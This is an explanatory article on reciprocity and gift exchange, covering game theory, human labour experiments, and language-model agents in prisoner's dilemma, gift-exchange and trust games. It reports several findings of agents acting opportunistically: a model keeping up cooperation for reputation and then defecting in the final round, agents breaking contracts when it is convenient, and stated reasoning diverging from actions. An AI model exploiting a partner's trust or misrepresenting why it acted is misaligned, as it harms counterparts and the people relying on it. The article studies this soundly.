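# Reciprocity and gift exchange among language model agents

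## What reciprocity is and how it is tested in AI agents

Reciprocity means answering help with help and harm with harm. People repay favours, return gifts and stop helping those who never give back. Much human cooperation depends on these habits when no contract or court enforces it. In the past few years, researchers have tested large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same situations. Companies have begun to use these models as agents that buy, sell and negotiate, sometimes with other models.

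*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 classic games. In one game, two players each choose J or F in each of ten rounds. If both choose J, each scores 3 points. If both choose F, each scores 1. If they differ, the player who chose F scores 5 and the other scores nothing. Choosing J therefore means cooperating (giving up points to benefit the other player), and choosing F means defecting (withholding that benefit). In one example, both players chose J for four rounds, and then the second player switched to F for two rounds while the first stayed with J. Three models took over as the first player in round seven. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose J again, citing the long-run benefit of cooperation to both sides. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also chose J, to maintain its reputation, and then defected in the final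 round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano chose F, calling defection the dominant strategy, meaning the option that scores higher whatever the other player does.

The replies from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are not typical of those models. Across all their cooperation games, Opus 4.6 cooperated in only 4.5 per cent of the rounds that followed an opponent's defection, and Gemini 3 Pro in 2.8 per cent. Single exchanges are useful for illustrating the choice a model faces, but judging how it behaves requires rates over many rounds.

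Each model here served as an LLM agent, meaning a large language model with a goal, a memory of past events and actions it can take. A program sends the model a prompt with the details of the situation, and the model returns the decision that the agent follows (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024, *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*). In a repeated game, the program adds the outcome of each round to the next prompt, so the agent's memory is often just a list of earlier rounds.

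### Kinds of reciprocity

Direct reciprocity means helping or harming someone in return for what they did to you. It requires repeated interaction between the same two parties, or at least a second move in which one can respond to the other. Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because of how they treated others. The two need never meet again, but information about past conduct has to spread. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes this requirement as a population continually assessing and sharing everyone's reputation. The Donor Game, in which agents give to strangers, tests indirect reciprocity.

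Reciprocity can also be divided into strategic and strong forms, according to why people reciprocate. Strategic reciprocators return a kindness because they expect a later benefit. Strong reciprocators return kindness, or punish unkindness, even when doing so leaves them worse off and no later benefit is possible. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, separate the two with a game that strangers play once and anonymously. Player A moves first, and player B sees the move before choosing. If both cooperate, each gets 5 points. If A cooperates and B defects, B gets 7 and A gets 0. B therefore gives up 2 points by returning A's kindness, with no prospect of being recognized or repaid. A strategic reciprocator defects in this game, while a strong reciprocator copies A's move. The anonymity matters because people who know each other may expect rewards or retaliation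 after the experiment.

### The donation game

Theorists usually study these choices in a simpler setting, the donation game. Each player chooses whether to give. A player who gives loses an amount c, and the other player gains a larger amount b. If both give, each ends with b − c, and if neither gives, each ends with 0. If only one gives, the giver ends with −c and the other player ends with b.

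Suppose a player who gives loses 1 point (c = 1) and the partner gains 3 (b = 3). Each player earns 2 points a round if both give and nothing if both withhold. But a player always saves 1 point by withholding, whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in a single round, as *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes, and it leaves each player 2 points worse off than mutual giving.

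Repetition changes this. Suppose the two players meet again and again, and each follows a harsh rule: give until the partner withholds once, then never give again. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that a next round happens at all. A player who keeps giving earns

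(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

A player who withholds today takes b from a partner who is still giving, and then 0 in every later round. Giving is at least as good as withholding when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. If δ is 1/2, steady giving is worth 2/(1/2) = 4, more than the 3 from a single betrayal. If δ is 1/4, steady giving is worth only about 2.67, so betrayal is the better choice.

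The threat behind the rule is also credible. Once giving has stopped, a player who gave alone would lose c and get nothing for it, so neither player gains by departing from the rule at any point in the game. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Two players who always withhold are also in equilibrium, however large δ is, so meeting the condition means that mutual giving can last, not that it will start. The threshold also rises towards 1 as the cost approaches the benefit. At b = c, as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out, a gift only moves points from one player to the other, so mutual giving creates no surplus.

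### What a known last round does

The derivation assumed a future without a fixed end. If both players instead know that round ten is the last, a gift in that round loses the giver 1 point and brings nothing in return, so both withhold. In round nine, both can foresee this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they withhold then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so two perfectly selfish and logical players never give, and each forgoes 20 points.

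Experimenters can avoid the problem by not telling agents when the game will end. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every game lasted thirty rounds, but the prompt said only that play would probably continue. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, so the last round tests how an agent plays when it has been told that no more rounds will follow.

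People cooperate more than backward induction predicts. In the human experiments that Affonso cites, cooperation in the final round typically settles between 10 and 20 per cent. One reason is that backward induction assumes each player is sure the other is selfish. If some partners would reciprocate even in the final round, a selfish player can gain by cooperating with them until then. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, calculated that in their own game, under simplifying assumptions, this strategy beats constant defection once 2.8 per cent of partners are strong reciprocators.

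Their experiment is the cleanest template for separating the two motives. Pairs of students in Tilburg played a game in which one player moved first and the other responded, and each round had a 60 per cent chance of leading to another. In this more general game, the threshold for δ is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the gap between that temptation payoff and the payoff of mutual defection. This fraction is again c/b in the donation game. With their payoffs, the threshold was about 0.61, just above the actual δ of 0.60, so self-interest alone could not sustain cooperation among players who all knew each other to be selfish. The experiment identified each second mover's type from their decisions in four cases, made before they learned whether the round was the last: the partner cooperates or defects, and the game goes on or ends.

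| Second mover's strategy | If the game goes on | If this is the last round | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building (strategic reciprocity) | Copy the partner | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the partner | Copy the partner | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | under 5% |

The remaining 13 per cent fitted none of these. Among people, most of the reciprocity in this game was therefore strategic. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2014) found broadly the same in a different game, where players' sacrifices were mostly consistent with selfish players looking ahead.

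Fehr and Henrich give a much higher figure. In the one-shot experiments they review, 40 to 60 per cent of second movers typically responded as strong reciprocators. Part of the gap probably arises because second movers in Reuben and Suetens' game who returned cooperation in the last round gave up 11 points to give their partner 12, so even a generous person had little reason to do it. The experiments in the review also let people return a small amount, whereas Reuben and Suetens' game offered only all or nothing. The 6 per cent figure is also based on a small sample, since it represents about two of thirty second movers. There is therefore no single human rate of strong reciprocity to compare a model against.

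### Reproducing, exploiting and breaking the norm

An LLM agent reproduces the norm if what it gives back depends on the kindness it received, even when no later benefit is possible. Affonso tests for this dependence by comparing how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated with how often it cooperates after its partner defected. For Claude Opus 4.6 the rates are 92.8 and 4.5 per cent. A selfish player following the harsh rule above would also show a large gap, so the test also needs the last round, where cooperation can bring no later benefit. In that round Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro fell to zero from above 54 per cent in round nine.

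Even the 56.9 per cent isn't conclusive evidence about strong reciprocity, because a last-round average mixes partners who had been kind with partners who had not, and strong reciprocity predicts cooperation only with the kind ones. Affonso adds that such models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The frontier models in the experiment also played only against simple programs with fixed rules, and they played each opponent only once in each game. Asking each model a version of Reuben and Suetens' four questions many times would provide better evidence.

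An agent exploits the norm if it draws gifts without repaying them, or if it uses mutual favours against outsiders. If an agent returns its partner's kindness for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth while the partner is still giving, the first nine rounds are strategic reciprocity and the tenth is exploitation. A third of the human choices in Tilburg followed the same plan, so this behaviour isn't unique to models. Exploitation of outsiders is harder to spot because the partners' dealings with each other look exemplary. Two sellers who each keep prices high as long as the other does are reciprocating faithfully, but their customers pay more. To detect this, an experimenter has to measure outsiders' payoffs too.

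An agent breaks the norm if its behaviour ignores what it received. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 per cent after defection, so its partner's conduct made almost no difference. An agent that always gives also breaks the norm. With b = 3 and c = 1, its partner earns 2 points a round by cooperating and 3 by free riding, which means taking the benefit and contributing nothing. Unconditional help may still be what an agent's owner wants, but it gives nobody a reason to cooperate. The average cooperation rate, which studies report most often, doesn't show whether an agent reciprocates, because an agent that cooperates half the time may be copying a mixed set of partners or choosing at random.

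### Why the results are hard to interpret

Language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, the usual name for the game with J and F, and advice on how to play it. A model that returns kindness in this game may be following a strategy from its training text, and might act differently in a purchase or negotiation that doesn't resemble the textbook game. Experimenters try to disguise the game. Affonso used neutral letters and changed them at random between trials, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) avoided the game's name and any mention of prison. But the payoffs are still visible, and a model could recognize the game from them because 5, 3, 1 and 0 are the standard values.

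*CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, argues by contrast that classic games don't pose a risk of training data leakage, because each is a whole class of games and behaviour varies between instances of the same type. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a model has memorised the solution to one payoff table, but it doesn't address whether the model has absorbed general advice for the class, such as "do what your partner did last time". The benchmark also includes 11 randomly generated games, which are a better safeguard than relying on variation between instances of a classic game.

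Prompts can also confound these tests because they often state the goal or norm under test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* instructed its models to maximise their payoff over a hundred rounds. A model that defects under that instruction may only be following it, as may a model that cooperates when asked to be fair. Such instructions also have unpredictable effects. Lu and colleagues describe an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated more when prompted to be selfish than when prompted to be competitive.

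Changes to a prompt that add no new meaning can matter just as much. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-5.2 the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player in different layouts, including plain prose, a bulleted list and a table. Across thirty runs per layout of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, changing only the layout moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. A cooperation rate of, say, 70 per cent is therefore worth little without the prompt that produced it. Comparing an agent's responses to kindness and unkindness under identical wording is somewhat safer, though the layout could still alter how strongly the agent reacts.

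Strong reciprocity by definition requires giving something up, and in the human experiments the money at stake was real, in some cases nearly three months' income. A model gains and loses nothing when its score changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, point out that researchers can only describe a payment in the prompt, and in their tests describing one made no substantial difference to how consistently four models chose. Those tests concerned dividing a budget, so they are weak evidence about gifts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests the effect of stakes by multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same factor. This does not change the threshold for δ, so in theory a payoff-maximising player has no reason to behave differently, and any shift is a reaction to the size of the numbers.

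For an LLM agent, "at a cost" can only mean a cost in the points or money that the prompt describes, so a returned gift can't be read as a sacrifice by the model. This matters less when judging an agent that trades with its owner's money, because the owner pays for every gift the agent returns and bears the loss from every partner it drives away.

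## How people repay a generous wage

An employment contract can set a worker's wage, but it can rarely set how hard they work. In *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange* (1982), the economist George Akerlof proposed that employers and workers settle the remaining effort through gift exchange, in which the giver hopes for or expects a repayment that no contract requires. The employer's gift is the part of the wage above the going rate, and the worker's gift is effort above the minimum that the employer can enforce. The exchange is only partly a gift because the rest of the wage buys the enforceable effort. Autor (2003) credits Akerlof with first formally stating the idea that norms and fairness affect effort. The theory also offered an explanation of unemployment, since a firm has no reason to cut a generous wage that brings enough extra effort, even when people without jobs would work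 for less.

### The gift-exchange game

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1993), in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?*, tested the idea in a laboratory market. Buyers offered prices, and each seller who accepted one then chose the quality of the good. Read as a labour market, the buyer is an employer who offers a wage w, and the seller is a worker who chooses an effort e between 0.1 and 1. The payoffs, which Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl (1998), in *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets*, set out in general form, are

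employer: (126 − w) × e

worker: w − f − c(e).

Here f is a fixed cost of taking the job, and c(e) is the cost of effort, which is zero at minimum effort and rises faster as effort increases.

A selfish worker who has accepted a wage chooses the lowest effort, 0.1, because more effort only adds to the cost. An employer who foresees this expects to earn 0.1 × (126 − w), which falls as the wage w rises. There are also more workers than jobs, so somebody will accept a wage that barely covers f. Selfish employers therefore offer the lowest wage, and selfish workers return the lowest effort.

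In the 1993 experiment, employers instead paid 72 on average, and effort averaged 0.45. An employer who pays 30 and gets minimum effort earns 96 × 0.1 = 9.6 points, while one who pays 72 and gets 0.45 earns 54 × 0.45 = 24.3. Engelmann and Ortmann (2002), in *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange*, calculate that even at the top of the scale, an extra step of effort created about four times what it cost. A step of 0.1 is worth at most 12.6 points to the employer, so it can't have cost the worker much more than 3, and the rise from 0.1 to 0.45 can't have cost much more than 11. Since the wage is 42 points higher, the worker gains at least about 31 points overall. A worker who takes the 72 and still chooses 0.1 gains even more, but leaves the employer with 5.4.

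The 1998 experiment indicated that employers paid well because they expected workers to repay them, rather than out of plain generosity or fear that workers would refuse a low wage. It added a market in which the experimenters fixed the quality, so sellers could not repay a good price. Buyers who had paid more than twice the sellers' minimum price in the original market pushed prices down towards that minimum in the new one.

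Engelmann and Ortmann object that the 1993 design made generosity too easy. The employer's payoff couldn't fall below zero at any wage up to 126, so a high wage carried little risk, and effort cost the worker very little. The selfish prediction was also at the bottom of the scale, so any careless choice looked like kindness. Carelessness alone wouldn't explain why effort rose with the wage, but the other two points are harder to answer. In thirteen sessions in Berlin and Zurich, they moved the selfish prediction away from the bottom and found little repayment of kindness but substantial punishment of unkindness.

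### Three ways to pay for effort

A later experiment made generosity risky. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, gave employers 10 tokens for each unit of effort, from 1 to 10, and subtracted the whole wage whatever the worker did. Effort of 1 cost the worker nothing, 4 cost 4 tokens, 7 cost 10 and 10 cost 20. Students in Munich played ten rounds, each with a different partner, and employers chose among these contracts:

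| Contract | Terms | Effort if everyone is selfish | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Wage, plus a fine of up to 13 that a shirking worker pays one time in three; costs the employer 10 to set up | 4 | −0.9 when the alternative was a trust contract; −9 when it was a bonus contract |
| Trust | Fixed wage and a request for effort | 1 | −2.4 |
| Bonus | Fixed wage and a promised bonus that the employer is free to withhold | 1 | 27 |

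In the first experiment, employers could offer only incentive or trust contracts. About half began with trust, but by the last three rounds more than 80 per cent of offers were incentive contracts. Workers responded to higher fixed wages with more effort, but not enough to cover the added wage. Each extra 10 tokens raised effort by 0.4 units, which brought the employer 4 tokens. An employer who paid 5 tokens and got effort of 1 earned 5, as did the worker. One who paid 25 and got effort of 2, roughly the average response, lost 5, while the worker earned 24. Incentive contracts earned employers 8.6 tokens on average when they demanded no more effort than the fine could enforce, and lost them 7.6 when they demanded more.

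The second experiment added the bonus contract, and employers chose it in nearly nine offers out of ten. None offered a pure trust contract. Effort averaged 5.2 under bonus contracts, compared with 2 to 3 in most rounds under incentive contracts. A selfish employer never pays a bonus, since the work is already done, and employers paid nothing in 21 per cent of the cases where the worker had given more than the minimum. But enough others paid well that each extra unit of effort raised the average bonus by 2.86 tokens, more than it cost the worker at any effort up to 7. The pattern held when the experimenters described the players as buyers and sellers.

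Both contracts depend on one side's fairness, but they put different amounts at risk. Suppose the two sides want effort of 7 and an even split of the gains. The work is worth 70 tokens to the employer and costs the worker 10, so each should end with 30. Under a trust contract, the employer pays 40 tokens before seeing any work, while under a bonus contract with no base wage, the worker risks only the 10 tokens that the effort costs.

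Fehr, Klein and Schmidt turn this into a prediction by assuming, from earlier experiments, that 40 per cent of people will split gains evenly and the rest care only about money. A fair worker under a trust contract picks the effort that equalises earnings, so 10e − w = w − c(e). One more token of wage then raises that worker's effort by at most 2/11, or 0.18. Since only 40 per cent of workers respond, average effort rises by 0.07 and the employer gets back 0.7 tokens for each token spent. Under a bonus contract, a fair employer equalises earnings by raising the bonus by (10 + c′)/2 for one more unit of effort, where c′ is what that unit costs the worker. A selfish worker with a 40 per cent chance of meeting such an employer gains from the extra unit as long as

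0.4 × (10 + c′)/2 ≥ c′,

which means c′ ≤ 2.5. The seventh unit costs 2 and the eighth costs 3, so the selfish worker stops at 7. Fair workers, who would mind being cheated, stop at 2. The predicted average is 5, very close to the actual 5.2. On this account, most of the effort under bonus contracts comes from selfish workers acting strategically, and the strong reciprocity comes from the employers who pay when they no longer have to.

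The same assumptions fit the 1993 result. In that game, raising the wage by 1 point costs the employer only e points, where e is the worker's effort, so a generous wage is cheap when the worker shirks. Fehr, Klein and Schmidt's model gives an average wage of 63 and effort of 0.46 for that experiment; the actual figures were 72 and 0.45. Whether a generous wage is profitable therefore depends heavily on the payoff function, even if people's sense of fairness stays the same.

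### Do incentives crowd out goodwill?

In *Contracts, Fairness, and Incentives* (2004), an earlier version of the study, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt let employers add a fine to a bonus contract. Employers who did so typically paid lower bonuses, and most employers preferred the bonus alone.

*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) studied the workers' side with 500 students in St. Gallen. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit earned the employer 35 points, and each unit above the first cost the worker 7. Employers could offer only a fixed wage in some rounds, and in others could add a fine or a bonus of up to 80 points. The bonus was binding here. An 80-point incentive could enforce an effort of at most 12, though workers could give more.

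When the incentive was strong enough to make the demanded effort worthwhile, almost no workers did more than was demanded. About three quarters supplied exactly that amount, and most of the others dropped to the minimum. Among strangers with no earlier experience of the game, incentives still raised effort to 6.3, compared with 4.5 under fixed wages. After the experimenters removed the incentives, effort fell to 1.8, compared with 4.2 in groups that had worked under fixed wages throughout. Among pairs who stayed together for the whole experiment, effort after a period of incentives was 12.6, compared with 16.9 in pairs who never had them.

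Gächter and colleagues attribute most of this loss to employers, who offered less once they had seen how people behaved under incentives. Among strangers without earlier experience, the average accepted wage was about 65 points after incentives and 132 without them. Workers who gave more than the minimum still repaid a higher wage at much the same rate as before. To separate the effect of lower wages from any change in workers' willingness to repay, the researchers estimated effort at an identical wage of 200. In the lasting pairs, they found no detectable difference. Among strangers who had played under fixed wages before the incentives arrived, the estimates were also close, at 4.4 and 4.5. Among strangers who started with incentives, estimated effort was 3.5 afterward, compared with 4.6 without incentives, because more of them chose the minimum. Lower wages are therefore the main cause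 in the first two comparisons, while in the third, workers had also become less willing to repay.

Workers who had not first played under fixed wages also stopped giving more effort for higher pay while a badly designed incentive was in force, that is, when employers demanded more effort than the fine or bonus could enforce. This happened even though a selfish worker would choose the minimum effort under such an incentive, just as under a fixed wage.

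### Gifts outside the laboratory

Workers in laboratory experiments choose a number to represent their effort in a few seconds, whereas an employee has to keep up the effort all day. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, hired people for short jobs, entering library data or raising money door to door, and paid some of them more than the advertised wage. The better-paid workers did more at first, but the difference disappeared within a few hours, perhaps because people get used to a wage and stop seeing it as a gift.

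In St. Gallen, by contrast, effort under fixed wages hardly changed over thirty rounds among strangers, falling from 4.5 in the first ten rounds to 4.2 in the last ten. The two results may be compatible, because a laboratory employer makes a new offer every round and the worker responds to each one separately, while Gneezy and List's workers received one surprise raise and then worked through a shift. If this difference explains the results, laboratory experiments measure the response to a new gift and overstate how much a permanent raise would increase effort.

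A later field experiment points to another difficulty, that a higher wage isn't a gift to everyone. *Fair Wages and Effort Provision* studied workers hired for a one-time job and compared their responses to a raise according to whether they thought the original wage was fair. Those who felt underpaid worked harder after the raise, while those who felt adequately paid or overpaid did not change. This fits the view that people have a wage in mind that they consider fair and hold back effort when they are paid less. Averaging the two groups could easily produce a weak effect, but that alone doesn't explain why the effect faded during the day. Mas (2006) found that performance can even fall after a raise if the raise disappoints workers.

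### Human benchmarks

The reciprocity slope is how much the return rises when the gift rises by one unit. Effort scales differ between experiments, so the table converts effort into its monetary value to the employer. At a slope of 1, an extra unit of wage pays for itself. The third row uses counts from *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games* (Tagiew and Ignatov, 2014), which reanalysed a Nottingham experiment with one employer and two workers. The employer could give each worker £1.60, and each worker could return up to £3, paying half of the amount returned. The slope in this row compares cases where both workers received the gift with cases where neither did.

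| One-shot experiment | Employer's return per extra unit of wage | Workers who gave the minimum after a generous wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, trust contracts | 0.4 | 43% (13 of 30, wages above 20) |
| Gächter and colleagues, fixed wages throughout | about 1.0 | 44–47% (estimated, wage of 200) |
| Tagiew and Ignatov | 0.3–0.5 | 46–62% (13 of 28 and 16 of 26) |

The second column is the better measure of selfishness, because workers who give minimum effort after a low wage could equally be punishing the employer. Around half of workers keep a generous wage and return nothing extra. Fehr and Gächter (1998) report that the vast majority of people in such experiments are either reciprocal or selfish, and Fehr, Goette and Zehnder, in *The Behavioral Economics of the Labor Market*, also describe strong differences between individuals. A player who returned 0.4 for every extra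 unit would match one human average but resemble few people, so the spread of responses matters as much as the mean.

These benchmarks apply only to partners who won't meet again. In St. Gallen, pairs who stayed together under fixed wages averaged an effort of 12 in the first ten rounds and 17 in the last ten, roughly three to four times the level among strangers. Much of that extra effort may be strategic.

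When wages are unkind, refusals are better evidence of reciprocity than low effort. All 15 of Fehr, Klein and Schmidt's workers who accepted a fixed wage below 10 chose the minimum effort, but selfish workers would have done the same. Workers turned down 8 of 29 enforceable incentive contracts with wages below 10, although meeting the employer's demand would never have lost them money. Workers may also respond to unequal treatment. In the Nottingham version where both workers decided at once, 25 of 26 returned nothing when only the other worker had received a gift, compared with 19 of 26 when neither had. That difference is barely significant, and it did not appear among first movers when the workers decided in turn.

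## Language models as employers and workers

About half of human workers keep a generous wage and return nothing extra, while the others give more than the minimum. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) made an early comparison with a language model by adapting classic laboratory experiments for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In the two-player games, a player can give up part of its own payoff to raise or lower the other player's. GPT-4 received no examples of earlier play. It reasoned step by step and then filled in a template with its decision.

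GPT-4 was less likely than people typically are to reward a partner's cooperation, but it retaliated strongly against moves it interpreted as uncooperative or harmful. It also gave fairness more weight than people do, which Leng and Yuan suggest may come from the training that makes models polite and helpful.

That concern for fairness makes the other two findings harder to interpret. Suppose a kind partner has left you to choose between 50 points each and a split of 40 for you and 80 for them. Someone who simply likes equal shares picks 50 each and seems reluctant to reward kindness. If a greedy partner has left a choice between 20 for you and 80 for them, or 15 each, the same person picks 15 each and seems vengeful. Neither choice depended on how the partner had behaved. To isolate reciprocity, an experimenter has to offer the same choices when the partner has done nothing beforehand and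 see whether the person chooses differently.

People can show the same imbalance, as Engelmann and Ortmann's workers did in Berlin and Zurich. An employer facing such workers should avoid insulting wages but has little reason to pay much above a fair wage.

### Which contract a model offers

In *The AI agent's dilemma*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) let model employers choose between incentive, trust and bonus contracts, and model workers then chose a costly effort level. According to Malenfant's (2026) summary in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, the models favoured enforceable incentive contracts, and more deliberation moved them closer to the equilibrium for selfish players. By contrast, the human employers studied by Fehr and colleagues chose the unenforceable bonus contract in almost nine out of ten offers when it was available.

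The payoffs from that human experiment show why a model might prefer the incentive contract. If workers are selfish, the contract's fine can enforce an effort of 4, worth 40 tokens to the employer. Setting up the contract costs 10 tokens and the wage has to cover the worker's effort cost of 4, so the employer can earn up to 26. Under a trust or bonus contract, a selfish worker gives the minimum effort of 1, and the employer earns at most 10. An employer who expects workers to be selfish can therefore expect to earn more with the incentive contract.

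With human workers the same choice was expensive, because incentive contracts lost money while bonus contracts were profitable. Bonus contracts also produced a larger joint gain for employer and worker. The average worker's effort was worth 52 tokens to the employer and cost the worker less than 10, for a joint gain of more than 40 tokens per contract, compared with 26 in the selfish equilibrium.

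Whether a model employer is wrong to offer an incentive contract with a fine depends on its workers. If model workers expect a selfish employer not to pay the bonus, they withhold effort, and the incentive contract is the best available. Models can then settle on the worse outcome even though none of them has miscalculated. The contract also has to be enforced, since *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current agents break contracts when it is convenient.

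The effect of deliberation is consistent with results in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026). In standard economic games, the chat model GPT-4o cooperated more than a payoff maximiser would and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. A worker like GPT-4o might give good effort under any contract, which would suit its employer, but a fine or a raise would then change little. A worker like o3-mini would respond to a fine but probably ignore a raise offered as a gift.

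### Gift exchange in M3-Bench

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 newer models in 24 games that mix cooperation with conflict, and records what the models write while they play. Fifty people recruited online also each played every game, both with and without messages, under the same payoff rules. One of the games is a gift-exchange contract with wages and effort on scales from 0 to 10.

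The behavioural measures in that game include the reciprocity slope, in units of effort, and shirking at high wages, which identifies workers who accept a gift without reciprocating.

The benchmark then scores two kinds of text. Claude Opus 4.5 acts as a judge and rates the reasons that a player gives for each decision, including whether they are selfish or considerate, how well they anticipate the partner and how far ahead they look. A language model also sorts each message into one of 15 types of social act, and the benchmark compares what players say with what they do. All scores run up to 100. The gift-exchange results for nine of the models were:

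| Model | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120b | 90 | 86 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88 | 85 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (reasoning) | 80 | 94 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 83 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (reasoning) | 83 | 91 | 80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-5 pro (reasoning) | 85 | 93 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 82 | 95 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76 | 74 | 80 |

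The table lists each of the three models labelled as reasoning models directly below a more ordinary model from the same developer. The reasoning versions scored 8 or 9 points higher on their stated reasoning and 8 to 19 points lower on their messages. Xie and colleagues found this pattern across the benchmark and call it overthinking and undercommunicating. Better reasoning about a wage offer did not reliably produce better conduct as a worker or employer. The behaviour score was 8 points lower for DeepSeek's reasoning version and 3 lower for Google's, but 3 higher for OpenAI's.

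Across the whole benchmark, the best models beat the human participants on task outcomes, but people were much more consistent across behaviour, reasoning and messages. This consistency matters in employment because a worker's thanks for a good wage are useful to the employer only if effort follows. Xie and colleagues warn in particular of cooperative behaviour accompanied by opportunistic reasoning, which a count of cooperative acts would miss.

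The reasoning scores deserve more caution than the behavioural ones. The behavioural scores are calculated from actions by fixed rules, but one of the models under test judges the reasoning. It gave its own reasoning in the gift-exchange game 82, which is lower than most of the other scores, so it shows no obvious favouritism, but it may still reward long and orderly explanations. The stated reasons may also not be what produced the decisions. For example, a worker that writes about fairness and gives an effort of 8 may have learned that such text usually accompanies such numbers.

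None of these scores gives the slope. A worker who always matches effort to the wage, with 2 for 2 and 9 for 9, has a slope of 1, and a worker who gives 8 whatever the wage has a slope of 0, yet neither shirks at a high wage. A score that combines slope with shirking, or that rises with payoffs, could rate them about equally. But an employer would want to pay the matching worker well and the constant worker as little as possible.

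The human slopes from the gift-exchange experiments therefore can't be compared with a score of 85. That comparison would require knowing the effort chosen at each wage and the value of a unit of effort to the employer. Xie and colleagues describe the scores as a profile and say that higher isn't always better.

### Trust games

In a trust game, a sender decides how much money to give a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back. The sender corresponds to the employer and the receiver to the worker, except that the receiver returns money instead of effort.

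In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) used a version in which both players start with 12 points. The sender can send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the experimenter triples the amount. Sending everything raises the players' combined points from 24 to 48, but a selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects that sends nothing. The table shows how much the receiver would have to return to repay the sender's gift, or to leave both players with the same amount.

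| Points sent | Receiver then holds | Return that covers the gift | Return that leaves both equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) |
| 8 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 16 (44%) |
| 12 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 24 (50%) |

A receiver who wants equal outcomes therefore returns 2 points for each point sent, and the share of its holdings that it returns rises with the gift. The share is a stricter test than the number of points, because the number can rise without any change in the receiver's generosity. A receiver who always returns a quarter of its holdings gives back 6, 9 and 12 points in the three cases, a slope of 0.75. It would also return 3 points to a sender who had sent nothing.

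Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot before Gemini) between November 2023 and January 2024. With no instructions about character, all three sent and returned far more than selfish players would. In a single round, they trusted the receiver about as much as people did. Repayment differed more, with ChatGPT-4 returning more than the human players and Claude and Bard sometimes returning more and sometimes less. ChatGPT-4's result doesn't match Leng and Yuan's finding that GPT-4 was slow to reward cooperation, although both teams used models from the same family. The games differ, and a web chatbot may have hidden instructions that the bare model doesn't.

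Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish changed its play more than switching the model or the version of the game did. Models told to be selfish sent and returned less than the human comparison group, people who had given away less than 5 of 50 units in a separate task. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they were instructed to be selfish while the people followed their own inclinations. A company that tells its purchasing agent to bargain hard may get one that bargains harder than a self-interested person would.

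A more serious weakness of the experiment is that each chatbot played against itself, with 30 one-shot games in a single query. The same model decided both how much to trust and whether to honour that trust, with the earlier games in its context, so it faced little of the uncertainty about a stranger that makes trust risky. The human data came from a testosterone experiment on 82 women, some of whom had received the hormone. Ou and colleagues also found that the models' responses to a partner's actions or to changed rules looked random rather than stable. This is a bad sign for reciprocity, which consists of responding to what the partner did.

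Newer models have played two simpler games that isolate parts of the trust game. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. A receiver in a one-shot trust game makes the same choice, except that it has already been given something, so the dictator game shows how much a model gives when it has nothing to repay. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing, a risk an employer also faces when it offers a wage.

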